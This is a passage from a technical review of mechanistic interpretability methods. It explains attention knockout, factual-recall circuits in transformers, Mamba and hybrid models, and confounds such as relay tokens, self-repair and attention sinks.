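| Name | Its description | Does the name take in the description? | 76.9% (layers 14–17) |
| Description | Its name | Does the description take in the name? | 76.2% (all layers) |
| Names and descriptions | Other options | Do the options read one another? | 78.1% (all layers) |

Only the edges from the marker to its own name and description had a large effect in these tests. When the edges to the name were blocked, the model chose the option with the right description on 77.5 percent of swapped questions, up from 23.1 percent. Accuracy on unswapped questions stayed at about 90 percent, so the block did not simply damage the model. Blocking the edges to the description made the shortcut stronger. The marker therefore receives information from both the name and the description in these layers, and the two compete.

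The other six kinds of edges are controls. Blocking any of them in any four-layer window changed the shortcut rate on the whole sample by at most 5.9 points. But when the block covered all 28 layers, preventing the options from attending to one another raised the rate on the selection sets from 58.8 to 74.4 percent, so that connection does have some influence.

#### Checking the code

A coding error can look like a finding. If the mask reaches the wrong layer, for example, a critical edge will seem unimportant. Fast attention software often does not expose the scores, so Khan and colleagues replaced the model's attention function with their own and checked it in several ways:

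- With nothing blocked, the modified model should reproduce the original. On 48 questions, the logits differed by at most 0.00006 and the chosen answers were identical.
- Replacing a layer's vectors with the same vectors should do nothing. The difference was 0.0.
- The attention weights of every head should add up to one. They did.

One should also check that the blocked weights are exactly zero and that every position can still attend to at least one token. If all the scores in a row are minus infinity, the softmax divides zero by zero. Some software uses a very large negative number instead, and a fully blocked position may then spread its attention evenly over all the blocked tokens.

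#### From a window to single layers and heads

The most damaging windows together covered layers 14 to 19. Khan and colleagues then blocked the marker from attending to its name in one layer at a time. Blocking layer 16 had the largest effect, lowering the shortcut rate by 41.2 points, compared with 50.7 points for blocking layers 14 to 17 together. Blocking layer 13, 17 or 20 alone lowered it by at least five points, so this attention matters most in layer 16, but other layers contribute.

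No single head was decisive, as replacing a head's output with its average lowered the rate by at most 8.8 points. Doing this for the ten most influential heads lowered it from 75.0 to 66.9 percent on the test sets. Unlike blocking one head's edges, this intervention removes everything the head does. One of the two heads with the largest effect, in layer 15, gave almost no attention from the marker to the name, and may prepare information that other heads use. Across all 448 heads, attention to the name had a rank correlation of only 0.01 with the effect of removing the head. Across the 13 windows, the correlation was 0.73, but the windows overlap, which makes that figure less reliable.

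Patching gave further evidence that the markers take up the name around layer 16. Khan and colleagues copied the vectors at the markers from a run with the original names into a run with swapped names. On the test sets, copying them after layer 15 recovered 14 percent of the lost margin for the right answer, and copying them after layer 16 recovered 70 percent. Restoring the vectors at the names became less effective over the same layers, because the markers had already taken up the swapped name.

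#### What remains outside the window

The edges in layers 14 to 17 matter most, but the name can also reach the marker through other layers. Khan and colleagues deleted all the descriptions so that the model had to rely on the names. On the full set of 951 questions, accuracy was 83.8 percent without a block, 61.5 percent when the markers could not attend to their names in layers 14 to 17, and 12.7 percent when they could not do so in any layer. Blocking only layers 14 to 17 is therefore enough for the description to determine the answer when it conflicts with the name, but the model can still use the name when there is no description.

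Khan and colleagues also ran the experiment on a version of the model trained further on examples with shuffled and replaced names. Its shortcut rate was only 11.2 percent on the sample of 320, but rose to 55.9 percent when they blocked attention to the descriptions in layers 14 to 17. The model therefore still used the names in those layers, but the training had made the descriptions strong enough to outweigh them. A second pair of models, trained without the two test sets, gave similar results.

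All the questions are synthetic, and all five versions tested come from the same model family, so the finding about layers 14 to 17 is established only for Laya. Khan and colleagues wrote down twelve predictions before running the experiments, and nine were wrong. They expected information to move from the names to the markers in layers 0 to 7, but blocking attention between them in those layers lowered the shortcut rate by at most 0.6 points. If they had tested only those layers, they would have missed the route.

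## A worked case: how a model recalls a fact

Attention knockout shows which positions information moves between, but not what the information is, so Geva and colleagues also read out the vectors at both ends of each connection. They took short factual prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by" from CounterFact and kept only those the model completed correctly, which left 1,209 for the 48-layer GPT-2 and 1,199 for GPT-J. They traced the first token of each answer, which is sometimes a fragment ("Wash" for "Washington").

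### Two points where information reaches the last position

Blocking the last position from attending to the words outside the subject, which express the relation, lowered the probability of the answer most in the earlier layers, by 35 to 45 percent. Blocking it from attending to the subject lowered the probability most in the middle and upper layers, by up to 60 percent (40 percent if the last position could still attend to the first token of the text). Information about the subject reached the last position in the same range of layers whether the subject came before or after the relation. When the relation came first, blocking attention to it had a larger effect that spread over more layers.

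In GPT-2, Geva and colleagues also blocked attention from the last position to all the subject tokens except one. When the last position could still attend to the final subject token, the model usually made the same prediction. When it could attend only to an earlier one, the probability of that prediction typically fell by 50 to 100 percent. This is stronger evidence than causal tracing alone had given that the last subject token has a special role.

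### What the subject's vector contains

Applying the final projection to the vector at the last subject token gives a list of related words. For "Iron Man" at layer 40 of GPT-2, the list includes "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Avenger". Geva and colleagues measured how rich such lists are with a score they call the attributes rate:

1. Retrieve 100 Wikipedia paragraphs with the subject as the search query, and keep those that have its exact name in the text or title (58 on average for the GPT-2 prompts).
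2. Split them into tokens and remove duplicates, common words and tokens of fewer than three characters. This leaves about 1,150 candidates per subject.
3. Project the vector onto the vocabulary and take the 50 tokens with the highest scores.
4. Calculate the share of these 50 tokens that are among the candidates.

If 20 of the 50 tokens are candidates, the rate is 40 percent. At the last subject token, the rate rose through the layers to almost 50 percent. In the middle and upper layers, it was far higher at this token than at the other positions tested. In GPT-2, the average of the subject's token embeddings had a rate of only 4.1 percent, so the layers must add most of these associations.

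To find out which sublayers add the attributes, Geva and colleagues set the outputs of ten consecutive MLPs, or ten consecutive attention sublayers, to zero at the last subject token and measured the attributes rate at layer 40. Zeroing early MLPs reduced the rate by about 88 percent on average, while zeroing attention reduced it by less than 30 percent.

### What attention writes at the last position

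The subject's vector holds many associations, but answering the prompt requires only one. Geva and colleagues projected the vector that each sublayer adds at the last position onto the vocabulary and checked whether the top token was the model's final answer. In GPT-2, it was for at least one attention sublayer on 68.2 percent of prompts, and for at least one MLP sublayer on 31.3 percent. In GPT-J, the figures were 76.7 and 41 percent.

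Blocking attention to the subject reduced the rate from 68.2 percent to 30.2 percent, and blocking attention to everything outside the subject reduced it to 31.5 percent. When the last position could attend only to itself and the last subject token, the rate was 44.4 percent.

When the answer ranked first in the attention sublayer's output, its average rank in the subject's own vector was 999.5. The sublayer therefore raised the answer from about thousandth place to first, rather than copying one that was already at the top of the subject's list.

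Part of the association may come from the attention weights. In 30.2 percent of these cases in GPT-2, at least one head's value and output matrices, applied to a token of the subject, placed the answer among the ten highest-scoring outputs. One head in layer 37, for example, maps "iPod" to "Apple". This check is approximate because it used plain token embeddings, while the head receives vectors that earlier layers have changed. Still, the result is evidence against the view that MLPs store facts and attention only moves them.

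### The three-step account and its evidence

Geva and colleagues summarize factual recall in three steps:

1. Early MLPs enrich the vector at the last subject token with many associations.
2. Information about the relation moves to the last position.
3. The last position uses the relation to extract the right attribute from the subject, mainly through attention in the upper layers.

The evidence for the first step depends heavily on projecting middle layers onto the output vocabulary. The model learned this projection for its final layer, and earlier layers may encode the same information in a form that the projection decodes poorly. Some of the rise in the attributes rate could therefore come from the vectors becoming easier to decode rather than containing more information. Geva and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but point out that the rate also rises in the last few layers, where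 the projection is more accurate. The rate also measures association rather than knowledge, since it counts any uncommon word from the retrieved paragraphs.

A separate experiment by Geva and colleagues gives better support. They gave later attention sublayers the subject's vectors from earlier layers. This reduced the share of prompts for which attention produced the answer by up to half, while doing the same at other positions had a weaker effect. The test does not require reading the subject's vector. It shows that the processing at the subject matters, but not that attention uses the added words in the list.

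For the second step, the knockout shows that the last position depends on information from the relation. Geva and colleagues did not decode that information, so the idea that it acts as a query is an interpretation.

The third step has the most support, because the knockout and the readout of attention outputs point to the same layers. But for almost a third of the prompts, no attention sublayer had the answer as its top token. Attention could still supply the answer in those cases if several sublayers each raise its score without ranking it first.

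### Partial contributions that add up

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, found such partial contributions in Pythia-2.8B, using 106 prompts about ten relations. They calculated how much each attention head's output at the last position directly raises the logit of each possible answer. They also separated what each head takes from the subject from what it takes from the relation. They describe four kinds of contribution:

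- **Subject heads** read mostly from the subject and raise attributes associated with it.
- **Relation heads** read mostly from the relation and raise many answers of the right type, such as countries.
- **Mixed heads** do both.
- **MLPs** at the last position also raise many answers of the right type.

Suppose the prompt is "The Colosseum is in the country of". A subject head adds 2 to the logits of "Italy" and "Rome", and a relation head adds 2 to those of "Italy" and "Spain". Each head alone raises a wrong answer as much as "Italy", but together they give "Italy" 4 and "Rome" and "Spain" 2 each, which makes "Italy" 7.4 times as probable as either.

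This changes the third step of the account. Subject heads often extract the same attribute whatever the prompt asks for. For example, one head raises the score of "basketball" for Michael Jordan even when the question is which country he comes from. So the relation does not have to select the right attribute before attention extracts it. The model can choose the right answer because it is the only candidate that both sources support. The relation can still influence where some subject heads attend, so the two explanations are compatible.

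A study that measured only the logit difference between "Italy" and "Spain" could miss the relation heads and so fail to explain why the model outputs a country.

Chughtai and colleagues call a head a subject head or a relation head if one source contributes more than ten times as much as the other, and they concede that this threshold is somewhat arbitrary. They did not measure how much of the model's performance each kind of contribution accounts for. Their prompts cover mostly neat categories such as sports and countries, where a relation head has an obvious set of answers to boost.

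### A remembered fact against a stated one

A prompt can also contain an answer that conflicts with the remembered one. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, gave GPT-2 small 10,000 prompts like "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". They used only facts that the model recalled correctly without the false statement. The model scored the stated answer higher than the remembered one in 96 percent of cases. The word "Redefine" cues the model to accept the statement, so this figure does not measure how often it would follow a false claim in ordinary text.

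In early layers, the vocabulary readout gives "Apple" its highest score at "iPhone" and "Google" its highest score at "Google" itself. At the last position, both scores grow through the layers, and the score for "Google" becomes clearly higher after the fifth layer, mostly because of attention.

Ortu and colleagues found that all the highly active heads attend to "Google", including those that favour the remembered answer, "Apple". The latter mainly lower the score of "Google" rather than reading "Apple" from "iPhone" and raising its score. Blocking all attention from the last position to "Google" would therefore remove contributions to both answers. To separate these contributions, one has to block individual heads or examine each head's output.

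### When one recalled fact leads to another

To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" by recalling each link, a model needs two facts, that John Lennon performed "Imagine" and that his spouse was Yoko Ono. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied such questions in six LLaMA and Pythia models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They removed questions that a model could answer from a shortened prompt, such as "The spouse of Imagine is", because the model could then answer correctly without using both facts.

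A method called Patchscopes supplements the vocabulary readout. It copies a vector into a second prompt that leads the model to describe an entity, and researchers then check what the model writes. This recovered "John Lennon" from early-layer vectors at "Imagine" even when his name was not among the top tokens of the vocabulary readout. A low attributes rate in an early layer is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing.

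The results suggest that the model identifies the intermediate person before it finds the answer. For questions that the 40-layer LLaMA 2 13B answered correctly, the person first became readable at the end of "Imagine" at layer 7.7 on average, and the final answer first became readable at the last position at layer 16.9. These averages include only successful readings, which were 49 percent of cases for the person and 71 percent for the answer. Using attention knockout and two kinds of readout, Biran and colleagues found signs that information moved between these positions in 71 to 97 percent of cases, depending on the model and on whether it answered correctly. This test was lenient because a positive result from any one of the three methods was enough.

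Attention produced the answer more often than MLPs did for single facts, but in all six models MLPs produced it more often for correctly answered two-step questions. One possible explanation is that the last position first receives information about Lennon, and the model then has to retrieve something about him there. This retrieval is similar to the enrichment that MLPs perform at the subject of a simple question.

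Models can sometimes recall both facts separately but fail to combine them. Biran and colleagues propose that the first step finishes so late that the remaining layers lack the knowledge needed for the second. To test this, they took a vector from a later layer, inserted it at the same position in an earlier layer and let the model continue from there. This method, called back-patching, runs the vector through some layers a second time. It produced the right answer for 32 to 66 percent of the questions that the models had previously answered incorrectly.

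These percentages count a question as repaired if any pair of layers worked. A 40-layer model has 780 such pairs, so the percentages don't measure how many failures one fixed procedure would repair. The timing evidence is also mixed, since the intermediate person became readable later in failed questions than in correct ones in four of the six models, but earlier in the other two. Still, the back-patching results show that many failures are not due to missing knowledge, and that another pass through the same layers can help. A model that writes down "John Lennon" before answering also gets another pass, and Biran and colleagues expect such written reasoning to work much better than back-patching.

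### Replications on other transformers

Choe and colleagues tested the enrichment step in 17 models, using 100 correctly completed prompts for each model. They replaced the attributes rate's exact word matching with a similarity measure, so a token also counts if its meaning is close to a candidate's. They then zeroed the outputs of five neighbouring MLP or attention sublayers at the last subject token.

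Cancelling early MLPs caused a large drop in most GPT models, as in the original study, and also in LLaMA-3.1-8B. Cancelling early attention caused a large drop in most Qwen models and in LLaMA-3.2-3B, so the difference does not follow model families exactly. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 gave inconsistent results.

Another test in the same study gave conflicting evidence. Choe and colleagues repeated Meng and colleagues' experiment of restoring a clean vector while keeping selected sublayers corrupted. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, when the attention layer with the most concentrated effect stayed corrupted, restoring the vector lost only 8 percent of its benefit, compared with 84 percent for the corresponding MLP layer. They consider this test unreliable for attention because information can bypass a single corrupted attention layer.

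But even the first test does not show that Qwen models store facts in attention. Attention carries the rest of the name to the last subject token. Without it, the vector at "Music" would contain little information about "Beats", and the rate could fall even if the MLPs stored every fact about the company.

The late movement of information from the subject to the last position has replicated more clearly. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (Endy, Grosbard and colleagues, 2025) found it in three Llama 3 models and two Mistral models. The paper's main question was whether this movement also occurs in models without attention.

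### Edges in a model without attention

Mamba is a family of recurrent language models. Instead of looking back at every earlier token, each layer keeps a state of fixed size and updates it as it reads. For one feature of the input, with value $u_i$ at position $i$, the state $h_i$ and output $y_i$ are

$$h_i = A_i h_{i-1} + B_i u_i, \qquad y_i = C_i h_i$$

$A_i$ determines how much of the old state remains, $B_i$ what the new token adds and $C_i$ what the layer reads out. All three can depend on the current token. There seems to be no edge to block, because everything from earlier tokens arrives mixed together in one state. But substituting each state into the next turns the output into a sum over earlier positions:

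$$y_i = \sum_{j \le i} M_{ij}\,u_j, \qquad M_{ij} = C_i\,(A_i A_{i-1} \cdots A_{j+1})\,B_j$$

The number $M_{ij}$ acts as an attention weight. Setting it to zero removes what position $i$ receives from position $j$ in that layer and leaves every other connection open.

Suppose $A$ is always 0.5, $B$ and $C$ are 1, and the inputs at "Music", "owned" and "by" are 4, 2 and 1. At "by", the weights on these inputs are 0.25, 0.5 and 1, so the output is $1 + 1 + 1 = 3$. Blocking the edge from "Music" to "by" reduces this output to 2. The output at "owned" is still $0.5 \times 4 + 2 = 4$, because that position still receives input from "Music". Deleting "Music" from the state would have changed both outputs.

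Because Mamba has no softmax, the knockout does not increase the remaining weights the way masking an attention score does. Mamba layers also contain a short convolution that mixes neighbouring tokens, and information can still flow through it after the knockout.

Endy and colleagues compared Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and GPT-2 on 672 facts that all the models recalled correctly, blocking nine layers at a time:

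| Source blocked from the last position | GPT-2 | Mamba-1 | Mamba-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Clear drop in the later middle layers | Same | Same |
| Relation | Large drop in early layers, then a weaker effect | Drop in late layers, then a sharp rise | Drop in late layers, then a sharp rise |
| The last token itself | Little effect | Drop in late layers, then a sharp rise | No comparable effect |

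The late movement from the subject also appeared in both kinds of Mamba, but the early movement from the relation did not. The relation arriving before the subject therefore seems to be a property of the transformers tested, not a requirement of factual recall. The Mamba models also lacked GPT-2's strong dependence on the first token of the text.

The rise in the last layers is unexplained. When the knockout blocked the last token in Mamba-1 from receiving information from its own position in the final nine layers, the probability of the right answer rose to nearly 1, even if it had been low before. Removing information about a fact should not make the model almost certain of it, so the knockout must also be changing something else. The curves for the relation rise similarly in the late layers, so the same caution applies to them.

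Endy and colleagues also sorted each layer's features by how quickly their state decays. Blocking only the slowest third on the route from the subject to the last token had nearly the same effect as blocking all of them, while blocking the fastest third had almost no effect. The formula partly explains this. Over four tokens, a feature that keeps 90 percent of its state at each step retains 66 percent, while one that keeps 10 percent retains 0.01 percent.

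### Models that mix attention with recurrent layers

Several recent open models combine attention with recurrence. Qwen3.5 has three recurrent layers for every attention layer, and Falcon-H1 runs both kinds side by side within each layer. These hybrids can move information from one token to another through the cached keys and values that attention reads, or through the recurrent state.

In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) separated these routes in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 and a 3-billion-parameter Falcon-H1. They let a model read a context, kept only the attention cache or only the recurrent state, and then asked a question. When looking up items from a list or dictionary, the models kept 64 to 98 percent of their accuracy with only the attention cache, but had zero accuracy with only the recurrent state.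 For instructions about which language to answer in, the recurrent state preserved 70 to 80 percent of the model's performance, while the attention cache preserved about 1 percent. With only the attention cache, a model told to answer in French could name French as the requested language but still replied in English.

Resetting half of a model's memory creates a combination that never occurs in normal use, which could explain some of these failures. Afendulev and colleagues therefore also combined the attention cache from one context with the recurrent state from another. In at least 99 percent of cases, the answer contained the value from the first context, in the language requested in the second.

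*The Key Handoff* (Kale, Baser and Vishwanath, 2026) suggests that the two routes also work together on a single answer. The researchers gave models stories in which a ball belongs to Alice and Alice is in the office, then asked where the ball is. They copied the vector at the last position into a run on another story, where Alice is in the garden. If the vector contains the answer, the second run's answer should shift towards "office". If it contains only the name needed for the next lookup, the answer should shift towards "garden".

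In hybrids that alternate recurrent and attention layers, the vector carried "Alice" up to a late attention layer, which converted the name into a location. Attention accounted for 95 percent of this conversion in Nemotron-H, although only four of its 52 layers contain attention. Replacing the outputs of selected recurrent layers with those from a story about Bob shifted part of the lookup to Bob's location, so these layers help carry the name to the attention layer.

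These studies disagree about whether recurrent layers can retrieve anything themselves. *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* (2025) concludes that they do not, because retrieval stayed nearly perfect with as few as 15 percent of the attention heads and collapsed without any. That shows attention is necessary, but a recurrent layer could still contribute when attention is working. Kale and colleagues wrote a different fact into the recurrent memory after the last attention layer. In four of seven hybrids, this multiplied the odds of the corresponding answer by 1.3 to 2.7. Such a change would raise a probability of 1 percent to at most 2.7 percent, which a test that counts only correct answers would miss.

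In a hybrid model, the recurrent layers may still carry information directly from the subject to the last position when attention is blocked. A flat attention-knockout curve therefore does not show that the last position can work without that information. A complete test would need to block the attention edges and set the matching $M_{ij}$ to zero in the recurrent layers, separately and together. It would also need to use facts the model recalls from its weights, such as the owner of Beats Music, because all three of these studies tested only retrieval of information given in the prompt.

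## When blocking an edge misleads

In ordinary transformers, as in hybrid models, a knockout curve can be flat even though the blocked route carries relevant information. The information may also arrive by another route, or later components may compensate for its loss. Conversely, the prediction can collapse even though the blocked edge carried nothing relevant to it.

### Information that travels through a relay token

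Even if "by" cannot attend to "Beats Music" in any layer, information about the company can still reach "by" through "owned", so widening the window of blocked layers does not prevent this.

Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, a study of where to put the question in a prompt that also contains an image. They tested Qwen3-VL-8B on 250 pairs of an image and a yes/no question. They blocked the final position, from which the model answers, from attending to one part of the prompt in all 36 layers. Without a block, accuracy was 57.6 percent with the question before the image and 58.8 percent with the question after it. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

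| Source blocked from the final position | Question before image | Question after image |
|---|---|---|
| Question | +0.4 | −5.6 |
| Image | −9.6 | 0.0 |
| Random text of the same length | +0.4 | −0.8 |

In both orders, the final position does not seem to need whichever source comes first. But the tokens in between can attend to that source and pass on its information. The question tokens can attend to the image when the question comes last, and the image tokens can attend to the question when it comes first. Abhinandan and colleagues found that the question does change the image tokens' vectors. A result near zero therefore shows only that the answer does not depend on the final position attending directly to that source. Accuracy also had little room to fall, since guessing gives about 50 percent if "yes" and "no" are equally common.

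Even the drop of 5.6 points does not measure everything the question contributes. Punctuation and the instruction to answer yes or no stand between the question and the final position, and these tokens can act as relays. To measure this two-step route, one can block each connection separately and then both together. The following values are invented:

| Blocked connection | Logit difference | Drop |
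|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | |
| Question to final position | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| Question to relay tokens | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Both | 0.4 | 2.6 |

Each block alone has little effect because the information can take the other route. Blocking both has an effect of 2.6, far more than the 0.9 sum of their separate effects. The test stops the relay tokens from attending to the question, because stopping the final position from attending to the relay tokens would also cut it off from the instruction to answer yes or no.

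If it is unclear which tokens relay information from a source, one can block attention to that source from progressively more positions. *Back to the Question* (2026), a study of distracting image content, blocks attention to the distractor first from the answer position alone, then from the text, then from every position outside the distractor. It counts both the wrong answers that a block corrects and the right answers that it spoils.

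Blocking relays can disrupt other computations, because the intermediate tokens may use the source for other purposes. Abhinandan and colleagues report that their wider blocks gave less clean results. When the question came first, extending the image block to the positions after the question lowered accuracy by 20.4 points, to about 37 percent. A model that had only lost access to the image should score at chance, so a score this low suggests that the block also disrupted something else.

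### Duplicate routes

Several heads or layers may carry the same information between the same two positions, which is the OR structure described earlier. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), a study of how models recover from corrupted input, removing four, six or all eight heads of a single layer left a small test model's accuracy close to normal, averaged over layers. One layer could still matter more than the others, but the result shows that removing an entire layer's attention can look harmless in a task that requires moving information between positions.

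The usual sign that blocking an edge has misled is that removing a high-scoring candidate edge changes little, while a wider block causes a large drop. Testing every combination is impractical, since 20 candidate edges have more than a million subsets. A faster check is to block all the candidates and then reopen each one while the others stay blocked. An edge that restores the prediction by itself can carry the information, even if blocking it alone had no effect. Geva and colleagues used the same logic when they left only one subject token readable.

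### Self-repair

When there are duplicate routes, the remaining edges may work just as they did before. In self-repair, later components change their output in response to the intervention, which hides part of its effect. Blocking an attention edge can trigger self-repair because it changes what the reading head writes, and later components read that output.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured self-repair in a 32-layer model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 factual prompts. They compared the direct and total effects of each attention sublayer at the last position. The direct effect was the amount that the sublayer's own output added to the logit of the predicted token. The total effect was the change in that logit when they replaced the output with one from another prompt and let all later layers respond. For most prompts and layers, the total effect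 was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large, since removing a sublayer also disrupts whatever depends on it.

Two responses to removing a sublayer explained the gap. In the examples, a later attention sublayer contributed more than before, and late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the leading token, lowered it less. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. At that rate, removing a sublayer that adds 1.0 to the logit of "Apple" would lower the logit by only 0.3.

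Kevin Wang and colleagues found backup heads in GPT-2 small and suspected that dropout caused them. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so it could train the rest to compensate. But McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so it must have another cause, at least in that model.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the measurement to single heads and ordinary text, including a million tokens for Pythia-1B. They define

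$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the right token's logit and replacing its output lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. They found self-repair in several model families, but its size varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the original effect, so the prediction improved when they removed a helpful head. One therefore cannot correct a knockout result by dividing it by 0.3.

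#### What causes it

Part of the compensation comes from normalization, which divides the final vector by a scale $S$ that grows with its length. Removing a head's output usually shortens the vector, so the new scale $S'$ is smaller and everything else counts for more. For a head whose output reaches only the final projection, Rushing and Nanda derive

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

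Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and removing the head reduces the scale so that $S/S' = 1.02$. The logit then changes by $0.02 \times 10 - 1.02 \times 0.5 = -0.31$ instead of −0.5. The two percent change in scale hides more than a third of the head's effect, even though no other component does what the head did. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization compensates for roughly 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat this figure as a rough indication.

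Another part of self-repair comes from neurons that counteract an earlier component. If a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. A few neurons often account for much of this effect, but they vary with the prompt. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

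Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does have one. They studied how four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal in these core neurons by a factor $\lambda$, where 1 is the normal value, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the neuron its value for the opposite statement. A later component's contribution to the right verdict then followed

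$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Suppose a later neuron contributes 1 on its own and has $\gamma = -3$. It contributes −2 in the intact model and +1 when $\lambda = 0$. Its contribution follows the same straight line throughout, though an ordinary ablation would make it look like a backup that had switched on. Ahmad and colleagues found a reliable slope in 68 of 81 later directions (mostly neurons), of which 52 opposed the core signal and 16 reinforced it. They chose directions linked to words for true and false, so these proportions do not describe the models as a whole.

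In this task, normalization explained at most 4.5 percent of the compensation examined. The 30 percent figure is a share of a head's direct effect, measured on general text, so this result does not refute it. The straight line is good evidence against a sudden switch in the components tested, but it does not show that all self-repair works without one.

Components also commonly oppose each other when nobody intervenes. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that neighbouring layers partly reverse each other's outputs in five of seven model families. When the strength of a layer's output changes, the next layer adjusts its correction. This would make a removed layer look less important than its output suggests. But GPT-2 shows self-repair without this pattern, so the pattern cannot be the only cause of self-repair.

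#### How to detect it

Self-repair shows up as a component with a large direct effect but a small total effect. Repeating the knockout with later heads and MLPs frozen at their outputs from the intact run can confirm it. If the drop is then much larger, those later components were compensating for part of the effect. The frozen version measures what the edge contributed to the original prediction, while an ordinary knockout tests whether the model can still perform well without the edge. Freezing also combines a changed input with outputs that the later components would not normally produce for it.

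Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, developed a way to find the backups. In GPT-2 small, removing the three name mover heads lowers the logit difference on the John and Mary task by only 0.28, from 2.57. Removing them together with eight known backup heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. The method therefore measures each remaining head's effect first with the name movers present and then with them removed, and ranks the heads by how much the effect grows.

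Gong and colleagues' method ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best method that used only the intact model. They also prove that methods using only the intact model can fail completely, because a dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have identical activations, gradients and individual effects. Their own method takes two extra runs per candidate, and the researcher has to know which main components to remove first.

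Self-repair is usually incomplete, so it rarely hides a strong component entirely. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that 30 percent of a large effect is still large. Components near a study's threshold for importance are more likely to be missed, since self-repair may hide much more of the effect of some than of others.

### Attention sinks

Blocking an edge can also produce a drop unrelated to the source token's content. The first position is the most common cause. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that the first token often receives the most attention in 98 percent of heads in LLaMA and other widely used models.

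One explanation is that a head's attention weights must add up to one, so the weight has to go somewhere even when the head has nothing to contribute. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) examines a head in Gemma 7B that acts when the previous token is an apostrophe. Otherwise, the head attends to the marker at the beginning of the text and changes the reading position's vector very little.

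Suppose such a head gives 0.90 of its attention to the first token, whose value is 0, and 0.06 and 0.04 to two other tokens with values of 2 and 1. Its output is 0.16. If we mask the first token, the other weights rise to 0.60 and 0.40, and the output becomes 1.6. The output is now ten times as large, although the blocked token contributed nothing to the original output. If this happens in many heads at once, the prediction can become much worse.

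In the factual recall experiments, Geva and colleagues found that blocking the first position usually lowered the answer's probability substantially, whatever token was there. Keeping this position readable reduced the largest effect of blocking the subject from 60 percent to 40 percent. In GPT-J, blocking the words outside the subject in layers 5 to 20 lowered the probability by about 20 percent, but by less than 5 percent when the first position stayed readable, so most of this early effect came from the first position. The late effects of the subject and the relation remained in both models.

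In the same study, the first position alone was not enough to supply the answer. When the last position could attend only to the first, almost no prompt had an attention sublayer whose top token was the answer. The first position can therefore be necessary without carrying the fact.

The remedy is to repeat the knockout with the first position readable. In "Beats Music is owned by", however, that position holds "Beats", so part of the subject stays readable too, and the 40 percent drop may understate the subject's role in such prompts. Starting every prompt with a beginning-of-text marker or a neutral word avoids this if the model then uses that token as its sink, which one should check.

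*BOS Summary* (2026) cites work arguing that a sink can carry global information and influence what the model generates. Under a causal mask, a sink at the first position cannot contain information about later words, but a sink further along can contain information about the words before it. Leaving that later sink readable may let information bypass the blocked edge.

Sinks are not always at the first position. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found that in an image generator, the first position received the most attention in fewer than 0.1 percent of cases. Interventions can also move a sink. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces the first-token sink to a learned bias in the queries, the first MLP's processing of the position vector, and the key matrix. Disrupting any of these weakens, removes or relocates the sink. One should therefore measure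 where attention goes before and after the intervention.

The same confusion may affect an experiment in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Misspelled words break into unusual tokens that attract a lot of attention. When Zhu and colleagues reduced attention to tokens with unusual vectors, accuracy on maths problems fell by as much as 31 points. They conclude that the model uses the fragments to reconstruct the intended words. But sinks also tend to have unusual vectors, with extremely large values in a few dimensions, so the intervention may have suppressed the sink too. A control that leaves attention to the sink unchanged would make the conclusion more convincing.

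### Unfamiliar activations and the choice of replacement

A knockout can produce internal vectors that no real prompt would produce. The model never learned to process them, so its behaviour may be hard to interpret. Endy and colleagues acknowledge that any change in probability could therefore come from the intervention itself. They think missing information is the more likely cause in their case because the effects were confined to particular layers.

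*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways in which replacing a value can hurt a prediction. Deletion removes information that the model needs. Spoofing inserts misleading information, so the model treats the prompt like a different one or receives contradictory signals. Only the harm from deletion shows that the original information mattered, and the amount of spoofing depends on the replacement.

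- **Zero** is easy to use, but a component whose output is always far from zero may never produce anything like it.
- **The average output** is closer to normal values. If a component always writes either 8 or 12, though, the average of 10 is a value it never produces.
- **An output from a random other prompt** is realistic by itself but may contradict the rest of the current prompt.
- **An output from a matched prompt** fits the context better but tests only the difference between the two prompts.

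Li and Janson propose optimal ablation, which replaces the component's output with the constant that does the least damage:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_X\, \mathcal{L}\big(M_A(X, a),\, M(X)\big)$$

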